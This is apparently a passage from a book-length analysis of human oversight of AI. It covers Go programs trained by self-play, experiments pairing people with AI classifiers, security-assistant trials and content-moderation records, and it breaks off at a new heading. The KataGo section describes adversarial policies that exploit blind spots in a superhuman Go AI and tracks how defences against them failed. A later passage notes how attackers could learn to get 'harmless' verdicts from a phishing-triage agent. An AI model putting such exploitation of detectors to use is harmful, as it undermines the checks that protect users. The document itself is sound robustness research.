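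People still supplied the rules of Go, a scoring method, a network shaped to fit the board, and the knowledge that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. An optimiser tuned the search settings. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, AlphaZero, the next program in the series, reused these settings. AlphaZero learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, and beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, although most of their games ended in draws.

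AlphaGo Zero checked its own resignations. To save time, the program resigned training games that looked lost, and it adjusted the threshold for resigning so that fewer than 5% of these resignations were in games it could have won. It measured this error rate by playing 10% of its games to the end without resigning. This works like a random-sample review, but it needs no reviewer because the result of the game shows whether resigning would have been a mistake.

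Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who took the result as evidence that such systems can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise. That is clearly right about Go, but human examples remained valuable in at least one harder game. DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which players act in real time and can't see most of what their opponent is doing. It began by imitating recordings of human games, and versions trained without this data were much weaker. An untrained system that acts at random in StarCraft will hardly ever carry out a sensible long-term plan, so self-play gives it little to learn from.

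OpenAI's engineers kept changing the network and inputs of OpenAI Five, a program that played the team game Dota 2, in the middle of its training. They did this partly because the game's publisher kept changing the game, and they carried over what the program had already learned. Later they trained a new copy with the final design from the start. The new copy took much less time to train and won nearly all its games against the original. The changes during training therefore saved the engineers from starting again whenever they learned something, but did not in themselves make the program stronger. The engineers still needed those months of work to arrive at the final design.

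### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

By the early 2020s, the strongest publicly available Go program was KataGo, which learned by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This kind of program, called an adversarial policy, exploits one opponent's weaknesses and doesn't need to be good at the game in general.

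The adversary started from random play and trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. A Go program normally searches ahead as if its opponent plays the way it does, but the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required running the network but not seeing its weights. A beginner would lose every game to KataGo and learn little, so the researchers started with an early, weak version. Whenever the adversary was winning often enough, they moved on to later versions, and then to versions that searched further ahead.

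A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary got KataGo to pass while behind on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

A second adversary, trained against the repaired KataGo, found a more serious weakness. The adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't detect the danger until one move before it loses the stones.

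The strength of a Go program depends on its number of visits, which is roughly how many positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. Even at 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training this adversary took about 2,220 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), about 14% of what it took to train KataGo.

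The adversary is bad at ordinary Go. *Human games*, the project's page of game records, reports that Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points. The adversary was at a slight disadvantage because it still predicted its opponent's moves as if it were playing KataGo, but the researchers doubted that a better model of Wang would have let it win. A novice can therefore beat a program that beats KataGo, although KataGo would easily beat the novice. A single rating can't describe these results, because it implies that a player who beats a stronger player will also beat weaker ones.

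Another member of the team, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, learned to use the attack himself by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer during play, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on a popular Go server, which ran a customised KataGo. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that a top professional would almost never lose with. He used the attack successfully against Leela Zero, a different self-taught program, as well. He had no access to the internal workings of these programs and could not train against them.

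This is good evidence for Mims's argument about opponents, because a person who learned the trick could repeat it against program after program, while KataGo kept making the same mistake. It also supports the warning about confidence scores. If KataGo had been set up to refer decisions to a person whenever its prediction of the winner was uncertain, it would hardly ever have done so while the trap was closing.

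KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts used it regularly, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. People had to build another program to look for these faults and then study what it did, since watching a very strong program play was not enough to find them.

### Attempts to fix KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This worked against the existing adversary, which lost all 50 games against a later network that used only 32 visits. But after the researchers gave the adversary another 1,155 GPU-days of training, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still using a version of the ring attack.

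Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. For the later versions, Wu had kept adding positions to the training games, including some that players on the internet had found. One of the new defences alternated between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against the adversary, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. Wu had suggested that the convolutional network might be the problem, because its method of judging whether stones are safe might not work for large groups.

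| Program attacked | Defence | Attack's win rate | Visits per move |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of this training | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine-round version | Repeated attack and repair | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | Different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

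The win rates can't be used to rank the defences, because they come from different attackers with different amounts of training. For instance, the higher rate in December 2023 doesn't mean that the extra training made KataGo weaker. But every defended program lost a large share of games to a variation of the ring attack that, according to Tseng and colleagues, humans could easily handle. The vision transformer was vulnerable even though it was strong enough to win two of three games against professionals, so the convolutional network is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. In self-play, a program only faces opponents with the same blind spot, so it gets little training that would correct it.

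They also found a different fault, in which an adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones and then uses the rule against repeating a position to stop it from recapturing. With only 6% as much training as KataGo, this adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it did worse when KataGo searched further. Wu added its positions to the training games in February 2024.

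Defence gave some protection. A separate adversary beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096. The original attack had won nearly every game against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. Defending against each attack also took fairly little computing once someone had found it. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. This suggests that most of the money for making such a system safer should go into finding faults, whether people or programs do the searching.

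No work published since has solved the problem, although the newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024 and later ones may do better. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method, MADRID, which needs no trained adversary to search for situations where a game-playing agent does badly. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), the attacker can remove some of the actions available to agents that learned simplified poker and other games by self-play. Targeted removals did much more damage than random ones, and the agents did not recover with further training. An ordinary poker opponent can't remove actions, so the result is more relevant to agents whose controls might fail or come under attack than to how easily agents can be beaten at poker.

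### Teams of people and chess programs

In all these Go matches, a person or a program played alone. Chess has a longer record of people and programs playing together. In 1998, Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played an exhibition match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which each player could use a computer during the games. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, and he concluded that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Six games are too few to be sure of that. No computer played alone in the match, so we also can't tell from the result whether a player with a computer was stronger than the computer alone.

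The 2005 freestyle tournament came closer to a test, because it let people and programs enter in any combination. Two American amateurs with ordinary computers won it, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They were good at deciding which positions their programs should examine more deeply. Kasparov argued that their way of working with the machines mattered more than their skill at chess or the power of their computers. This is probably the best-known example of a person improving a strong program, but it was one tournament, and the teams differed in their programs, hardware and preparation as well as their people.

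The theory of deferral suggests why the advantage might not last. In 2005, chess programs still misjudged some kinds of position, so a person who could recognise those positions could correct the program. As the programs improved, such positions became rarer, while the person's error rate stayed about the same. Eventually, a person who overrules the program will usually replace a better move with a worse one. Gwern's argument about the drawbacks of human approval also gives reason to expect this result.

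Correspondence chess is the natural place to check whether people improve on a program's choice of moves, because players have days for each move and the main international federation lets them use programs. At the highest level, nearly all games now end in draws. Perhaps neither player adds anything, or both add about the same amount. Chess may also be a draw with good play on both sides, which would leave a skilled person no room to show an advantage. A better test would give a person and an automatic script the same program, hardware and time, and start their games from unbalanced positions so that fewer ended in draws. It seems likely that people add very little to the choice of moves, but the draws don't prove it without such a test.

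### Where the comparison with moderation breaks down

Mims was right that Go systems needed people for tuning, but wrong that they needed people to choose strong moves. Systems could already choose strong moves on their own before his column appeared, and AlphaGo Zero did not need human games for training either. KataGo's users, its developer and outside researchers were still finding and repairing its faults in 2024. This tuning can be done between games, so it does not support the idea that a person should approve each move.

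A person on the loop, with the right to intervene, could have helped against the ring attack if they had known about it. Amateurs can learn to recognise the ring, so this operator could have stepped in when one appeared and otherwise left KataGo alone. Intervening whenever a move looked odd would probably have made KataGo weaker, since strong programs often play moves that people don't understand.

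Content moderation systems also face opponents who look for blind spots. Tseng and colleagues argue that if researchers can't make a program reliable in Go, where the rules are fixed and programs play far better than humans, they will probably find it harder in more open settings. They seem right about the number of possible tricks, since a Go player can only place a stone or pass, whereas a spammer can change the words, the picture, the account or the time of posting. But KataGo stayed the same while the researchers attacked it, and they could attack it millions of times. A platform can limit repeated attempts, ban accounts and change its classifier during an attack, so a 97% win rate against KataGo is weak evidence of how often spammers get through.

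The success of self-play carries over even less well to content moderation. AlphaGo Zero could learn from 4.9 million games because the rules of Go determined who had won each one. A debate between two copies of a classifier can't establish whether a post was bullying or a joke unless someone has already supplied a standard for judging the debate. People have to label examples, then label new ones when the rules or the slang change. All losses in Go also count the same, while a platform has to decide how many wrong removals it will accept to avoid leaving up one more harmful post.

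Even in Go, people had to choose a scoring rule. Human players normally agree at the end of a game which stones are dead and remove them, but this is hard to define for a program, so KataGo trained under a simpler rule that counts every stone left on the board. Wang and colleagues' first adversary won by using that difference. KataGo passed with a few of the adversary's stones still in its territory, so under the simpler rule the territory didn't count. Two Go players would have little trouble agreeing that the stones were dead, but two moderators may disagree about whether a post is bullying even after reading the rules.

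## Controlled experiments with people, AI and both together

Outside games, researchers can compare people with machines by giving the same cases to people alone, to an AI system alone, and to people who use the AI system. Someone has to establish the right answers beforehand. The experiment needs all three conditions to show whether people do better with the AI than without it, and whether they do better than the AI alone.

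### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, AI alone and both together performed. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74 published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 results. They converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

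AI advice usually helped people, who did better with it than alone (average g = +0.64). But people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (average g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so using only the stronger one would on average have given better results.

The result depended heavily on which party was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = +0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for several tasks:

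| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

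This is weak evidence against the deferral rule, under which a reviewer who is worse than the machine on average can still reduce errors. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, people received the AI's input and then made the final decision. Under the deferral rule, they would have decided only the cases where they were likely to do better than the AI. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive (g = +0.22), but it was based on only four measurements and could easily be chance.

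Having the AI explain its answer or show its confidence, two popular remedies, made no clear difference on average to how well combinations did. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that studies in which AI helps people are more likely to be published, so the +0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better party.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and argued that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. The typical experiment had one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right, and the median number of cases was 30. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback.

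When people got explanations without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30, but the 95% interval was −0.18 to +0.48. None of the papers varied feedback within an experiment, so those that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways. It is still plausible that feedback helps people use explanations, because someone who never finds out which explanations were wrong can't learn to distrust the bad ones.

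If Berger and colleagues are right, people will find it hard to learn in moderation and security work, because they seldom hear about the harm they missed. A company can supply some of this feedback by mixing in cases with known answers and telling reviewers how they did.

### Rules for when to trust a moderation model

Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested a way to use people's judgment without having them read every comment. They recruited 240 crowdworkers to act as moderators working with a model that detects toxic comments. Each participant searched a set of comments for a keyword, looked at the model's predictions for the results, and decided whether to trust the model on comments containing that word. The system would then report a comment only if it contained an approved word and the model classified it as toxic.

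This is tuning and not review, so the work doesn't grow with the number of comments.

The participants' rules for when to trust the model made it more precise. When the model had been trained on comments like those it was judging, combining it with these rules also worked better than the model alone or the keyword rules that many volunteer moderators on Reddit use. When the model had been trained on a different kind of comment, the participants' rules still improved it, but simple keyword rules did better than the combination.

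Lai and colleagues measured how many comments the system reported and how many of those reports were right. They left out recall, arguing that volunteers don't have time to find every toxic comment. This is reasonable for a small forum, but it favours keyword rules, which aren't penalised for missing toxic comments that use coded language to avoid the listed words. The researchers also mention an informal trial on a Reddit forum, where the moderators asked them to shut down a version of the model because it raised so many false alarms.

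### Moderators against multimodal models

By 2025 a company could show a general-purpose model a video and ask whether it broke a rule. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) compared six such models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The task was brand safety, which means finding videos that advertisers don't want next to their advertisements. The three categories were drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. The reviewers and the models saw at most the first minute of each video.

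The paper reports F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |

Human review cost about 65 cents a video, while the cheapest of the best models cost about 2 cents. The model with the highest recall found as many risky videos as the human reviewers did, but it flagged many more harmless ones.

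The human score is probably too high. The reviewers labelled the videos, and a senior colleague then checked a sample of the labels to measure their accuracy. People tend to agree with a colleague's answer when they see it before making their own judgement, and where nobody checked, the study treated the reviewer's label as the correct answer. A fairer test would have had a separate panel label the videos without seeing either set of answers.

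All four authors worked at Zefr, which sells brand-safety services to advertisers. They conclude that people are more accurate but models are much cheaper, and they recommend combining the two, which they say brand-safety companies typically do already. But they released the dataset, so others can check the results.

Levi and colleagues propose using a model as a first filter and having people check what it flags, but they did not test this. Their figures imply that Gemini 2.0 Flash would flag about 960 of the 1,500 videos. If each video takes equally long to review, human review would cost about $620 instead of $974. This saving is fairly small because more than half of the videos in the sample were risky. The filter would remove far more of the work on a platform where 1% of videos are risky.

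The models often misread context. All six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two did the same with a video about a lawn care company titled "grass dealer". People made such mistakes too. A human reviewer did not flag a clip about the fictional serial killer Dexter that every model correctly flagged.

Levi and colleagues report that the models did worse in languages other than English, which made up about two-thirds of the sample. This matters for any platform that would replace its reviewers everywhere at once. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the gap and the particular mistakes may be out of date. None of the three categories was hate speech, where satire and coded language are probably hardest to judge.

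### Splitting cases by the AI's confidence

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) came closer to testing the deferral rule. *Human-AI Complementarity* describes the task, which was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users was accurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that breaks a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations as evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a rating. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common rating. They measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that rating.

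The AI rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Raters recruited online were correct 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote, so having people rate every sentence would have made the results worse.

The researchers then gave people only the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority vote 71.3%. Using people's ratings for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The deferral rule predicts this gain, which occurred because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new sentences.

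The gain was also expensive. Each sentence took roughly 13 minutes of raters' work (about 5.5 ratings at about 25 an hour). This review lowered the chance of error on these sentences by 10.8 percentage points, so under the deferral rule it pays for itself only if a wrong rating costs more than about two hours of a rater's wages. The review may be worth that for data that will train or test a model, but hardly for an ordinary post.

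### Which kinds of help misled raters

Jain and colleagues next asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They split the raters into ten separate groups. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table compares the main versions with no help, on the same 280 sentences:

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
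|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better | No clear change |
| The AI's rating only | Better | No clear change |
| The AI's rating and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and rating | Better | Worse |
| Two AI arguments for opposite ratings | No clear change | No clear change |

With the search results and quoted evidence, raters got 79.3% right when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% without help. When the AI was wrong, they did no worse than raters without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and rating raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but led raters to over-rely on the AI when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

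Raters may have ignored the two opposing arguments, which were twice as long as any other kind of help. The researchers hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides, so this was not a strong test of debate as a method.

A company that sends uncertain cases to human reviewers would do well to show them the evidence without the AI's verdict. Many review screens show only the verdict.

When a new round of raters had evidence to help them, the accuracy of the whole system rose to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people who had taken part before could join this round. By a later round, the accuracy of raters without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Evidence then made no clear difference, and the full output with ratings and confidence made raters less accurate than they were alone, so h in the formula fell. The best kind of help depends on how skilled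 the reviewers are, so a company has to keep testing which kind to give them.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a less encouraging follow-up, reports that combining human and AI judgments over a wider range of tasks added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of the items. The paper treats this as a low limit on the possible gain, but 8.9 points would be a large improvement, and the combination captured less than a twentieth of it. The harder problem seems to be knowing which items to give to people. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) makes the general point that combining people and AI helps only if they make different errors and there is a way to exploit the difference.

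### Microsoft's trials of Security Copilot

Security companies have run randomised trials with professionals. Microsoft tested Security Copilot, its own AI assistant for analysts, in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024). Half of the participants had Copilot. All of them were given two simulated attacks, one involving ransomware and the other financial fraud by email. They answered questions about the attackers' scripts, the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary.

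Among 147 security professionals, those with Copilot scored 7% higher than those without it and took about 23% less time for the same accuracy. But they were 26% slower on the response task, perhaps because it was short and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open. Among 149 novices, those with Copilot scored 35% higher.

The trial had no AI-only arm, and the scores show why it needed one:

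| Average score out of 15 | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Novices | 7.15 | 9.67 |
| Professionals | 9.07 | 9.74 |

With Copilot, participants who weren't required to have security experience did almost as well as professionals. Copilot may have taught them a lot very quickly, or they may just have been passing on its answers. The comparison isn't exact, because the two groups took the test in separate rounds and the professionals had none of their usual tools. Edelman and colleagues also warn that their tasks closely matched what Copilot could do.

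Participants with Copilot could paste in the summary it wrote. A language model counted how many of 15 key facts each summary contained, and professionals with Copilot included 49% more than those without it. The researchers did not ask the grading model to look for unsupported claims, so a summary with invented details could score as well as an accurate one. In a real investigation, an invented detail could send the team to the wrong machine.

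Participants also misjudged how much time they saved. Novices with Copilot thought it had saved them 38 minutes, but novices without it took only 5 minutes longer, partly because many of them gave up. Analysts' enthusiasm is therefore an unreliable measure of how well such a tool works.

### When analysts check a phishing agent

A later Microsoft trial allows a comparison with the AI alone, although the AI alone was not one of its experimental groups. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an AI agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. Each of 167 outside analysts judged 25 emails from a set of 93 that Microsoft staff had reported. Of the 93, 11 were malicious. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it called malicious listed first. A second group got the emails in the same order but didn't know about the agent.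 A control group got them in random order.

Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of that gain came from leaving out the emails that the agent classified as harmless, which no person would read.

The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so analysts could only lower its accuracy, and they confirmed 88% of its correct "malicious" verdicts. To see what happens when the agent is wrong, Bono planted false verdicts with plausible reasons, so that the agent's precision and recall were both 80%. According to Bono, this is close to what Microsoft measures internally on large samples. The results below assume that analysts check only the emails the agent flags:

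| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Analysts alone | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Agent alone, as set by the planted errors | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agent, then analysts | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Analysts working with the agent do much better than analysts alone, which is the comparison Bono reports, but slightly worse than the agent alone. For every 10 malicious emails, the agent catches 8 and raises 2 false alarms. The analysts then clear about one of the false alarms and dismiss about one of the real attacks. The trial's scoring gave four times as much credit for recognising a malicious email as for a harmless one, so by that standard the analysts did more harm than good. However, the gap is small, and the planted false alarms were based on only five emails. The analysts also worked from screenshots and files, and couldn't ask recipients whether they had expected the message.

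The trial's control group also makes it possible to separate automation bias from the difficulty of the emails. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, 54% of the analysts who saw the verdict agreed, but 48% of the control group made the same mistake without seeing it. The verdict made little difference, so analysts probably erred mainly because these emails were hard to judge. When the agent wrongly called an email harmless, the verdict clearly misled analysts. Of those who saw it, 46% missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group.

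Analysts had reason to trust the agent's "harmless" verdicts. The researchers had told them that 95% of these were correct, which was true in the trial, and analysts who saw the verdicts flagged far fewer harmless emails by mistake. Bono concludes that people should not review emails the agent judges harmless at all, and the product already closes them automatically.

Whether this is right depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. Based on the trial's figures, analysts who reviewed the emails the agent had called harmless would raise about five false alarms for each attack they caught. If a missed attack is only four times as bad as a false alarm, as in the trial's scoring, the review isn't worthwhile. But one stolen password can let an intruder into a whole company, which could easily be worse than five wasted investigations. Reviewing only a random sample would take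 less work, and hiding the agent's verdict from analysts should help them find its mistakes.

### The study of 148 analysts

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran a similar study of an AI agent made by Dropzone AI. *Beyond the Hype* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) compared analysts' performance in simulated investigations with and without the agent. Each of the 148 participants worked through two scenarios. According to Dropzone AI, the control group worked manually with two ordinary security products, AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel. The Alliance reported in its press release (2025) that analysts with the agent were faster and more accurate.

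IT Brief New Zealand reports that the researchers assigned participants at random and scored them against model answers from experts. Dropzone AI, a corporate member of the Alliance, supported the project. The Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data, and the company reportedly did not influence the findings. Dropzone AI calls the study independent, but that is too strong a term for a test of its own product that it helped to support.

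The study had no AI-only arm either, which is strange because the product is an agent that investigates alerts by itself, and a buyer would want to know how often it is right without an analyst. The choice of cases also favours keeping people involved. According to the report, as quoted in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the study used escalated alerts, in which people have to validate a malicious finding. Most of a SOC's work comes earlier, in deciding which alerts to escalate.

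### Rare attacks, long shifts and changing opponents

These experiments needed many harmful cases to have enough to measure. More than half of the brand-safety videos were risky, and a fifth of the emails in each phishing queue were malicious. An analyst who expects an attack every few minutes will probably look harder than one who hasn't seen a real attack all week. A set of 93 emails also has less than a 1% chance of including a kind of attack that appears in one reported email in 10,000. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that a person who prevents a few disastrous errors may be worth keeping even if the AI is more accurate on average. Average accuracy on 30 ordinary cases doesn't show whether people prevent such errors.

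The sessions were also short. DeepMind's raters worked for one to three hours, and the phishing analysts judged 25 emails while competing for a bonus. Neither study could measure the alert fatigue that builds up over months of false alarms. But short trials can also underestimate people. DeepMind's raters improved with practice, so their results would have looked worse if the trial had stopped after the first round.

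Researchers also need an answer key, which gives a single answer even to cases where people disagree. DeepMind's raters could call a sentence "disputed", but the scoring then counted it as inaccurate. This loses some information about disputed facts, and the loss could matter more in moderation, where disagreement may be the main reason to ask a person.

Nobody in these experiments was trying to beat the system being tested. The people who wrote the phishing emails did so before the trial, without knowing how the agent would judge them. An attacker who learned to get a "harmless" verdict could keep sending the same kind of email, much as Pelrine repeated the ring attack against one Go program after another. Analysts who saw the verdict would miss nearly half of these emails, and a company that closed them automatically would miss them all until something else went wrong.

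## Operating records of content moderation

Platforms' records cover years, whereas a controlled experiment ends after a few hours, before spammers adapt or wronged users complain. The records include two periods when companies relied less on human reviewers. The first began suddenly in 2020, when the pandemic closed offices. In the second, since 2025, companies have deliberately shifted more of the work to language models.

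### Reviewers sent home in 2020

In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent most of their reviewers home because of the pandemic. Many couldn't do the job there, partly because the companies didn't want contractors opening private or disturbing posts on home computers. The classifiers kept running with far fewer people to check them. This was a natural experiment, because an outside event made a change that a researcher would otherwise have had to arrange, and its timing didn't depend on whether the classifiers were ready.

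YouTube let its software remove videos that a person would normally have reviewed first, and accepted that more of the removals would be mistakes. It removed more than 11 million videos between April and June, compared with about 6 million in the previous three months. Users appealed just under 3% of removals in both periods, but YouTube reinstated about half of the appealed videos in the April to June period, up from about a quarter in the earlier one. Since the appeal rate was about the same, the removals had probably become less accurate.

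Facebook had relied heavily on people to judge posts about self-harm and child exploitation. With fewer reviewers at work, the number of self-harm posts it acted on fell by nearly half on Facebook and by more than three-quarters on Instagram. Action against child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram fell by about half. Both Instagram figures recovered the following quarter, as reviewers came back. It seems unlikely that people posted so much less of this material for only three months, so a lot of it probably stayed up.

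Other changes at the time make the effect of having fewer reviewers hard to isolate. Lockdowns changed what people posted and how much. YouTube deliberately changed its removal threshold, so its extra removals reflect that policy as well as the quality of its classifier. Facebook stopped offering many users an appeal, which makes its reinstatements that spring hard to compare with earlier ones. It also extended its automatic detection of hate speech to more languages, and removed more hate speech than before. Even so, both companies faced the same problem, because a platform without reviewers to sort uncertain cases has to remove most of them or leave most of them up.

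YouTube had begun bringing reviewers back by September. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the machines were less precise than people. He also defended the automated removals, because more than half of the 11 million videos were removed before any user had watched them. Removing a video after a million people have seen it prevents much less harm, even if the reviewer's decision is right. Classifiers have improved a great deal since 2020, so the error rates from that spring are out of date.

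### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

Article 20 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to let users challenge a removal, a suspension, or a decision to leave up something they reported. Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions on these complaints, and forbids companies from making those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means".

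The ban covers only complaints, so a platform may remove a million posts without any person reading them, provided that staff take part when users complain. Article 20(6) sets no minimum review time or maximum error rate. A company might be able to claim compliance by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends, though a court could disagree. The largest platforms must also publish how they use automation, their own estimates of its error rate, and how many moderators they have for each official EU language.

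Users who are still unhappy can go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the 12 months to March 2026 for one such body, which hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. It checks whether the platform followed its own rules:

| What the platform had done | Cases reviewed | Decided against the platform |
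|---|---:|---:|
| Left reported content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All cases | 2,907 | 59% |

The overall rate depends heavily on who complained and about what. Nearly half of the reviewed cases concerned posts that someone had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up, and the centre overturned 70% of those decisions. Without those cases, the overall rate would be 48%. The rates also combine decisions by people with decisions by machines, so we can't tell from them which of the two make more mistakes.

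The centre made another 7,378 decisions by default, in the user's favour, because the platform had not sent it the content. Adding these to the overturned cases would suggest that platforms lost 88% of all disputes, but nobody had examined the posts in the default cases. Most of the default decisions concerned suspended accounts. According to The Public's *Facebook leaves no room for appeal*, Meta supplied evidence in fewer than 100 of 4,600 such disputes. A user can therefore wait two months and win by default without getting the account back.

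### Why appeals are not a random sample

People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so mistakes are far more common among appeals than among all decisions. A 59% overturn rate on appeal therefore overstates the share of all decisions that platforms get wrong.

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them by mistake. If 20% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 1% of the other users do, the platform receives 1,000 appeals against mistaken removals and 950 against correct ones. Reviewers who make no mistakes would then overturn 51% of the appealed removals, although only 5% of all removals were wrong.

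The overturn rate can also understate how often moderation is wrong. Some wronged users never appeal because they don't expect anyone to read their appeals, and a reviewer who misreads a post for the same reason as the classifier will uphold the mistake. Overturn rates are more useful for tracking one platform over time, as long as users remain about as likely to appeal. On YouTube, that likelihood stayed roughly the same in 2020.

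Meta publishes an error rate for all content, which avoids the problem with appeals but doesn't show what share of removals are wrong. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (Meta, 2026) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. It gives the total only as hundreds of billions of pieces. If the total were 300 billion, up to 300 million wrong removals would fit the claim. Meta presents this as data on "enforcement precision", but precision is the share of removals that are correct, and Meta's total is almost entirely content that no one would consider removing. If Meta removed 1% of all content, as many as one removal in ten could be wrong. The true figures may be much better than these limits, but to show that, Meta would have to report wrong removals as a share of all removals.

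Meta also reports that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very short time in late 2025. Human reviewers make mistakes too, but many of them are unlikely to start making the same new mistake at once.

### Meta moves review to language models

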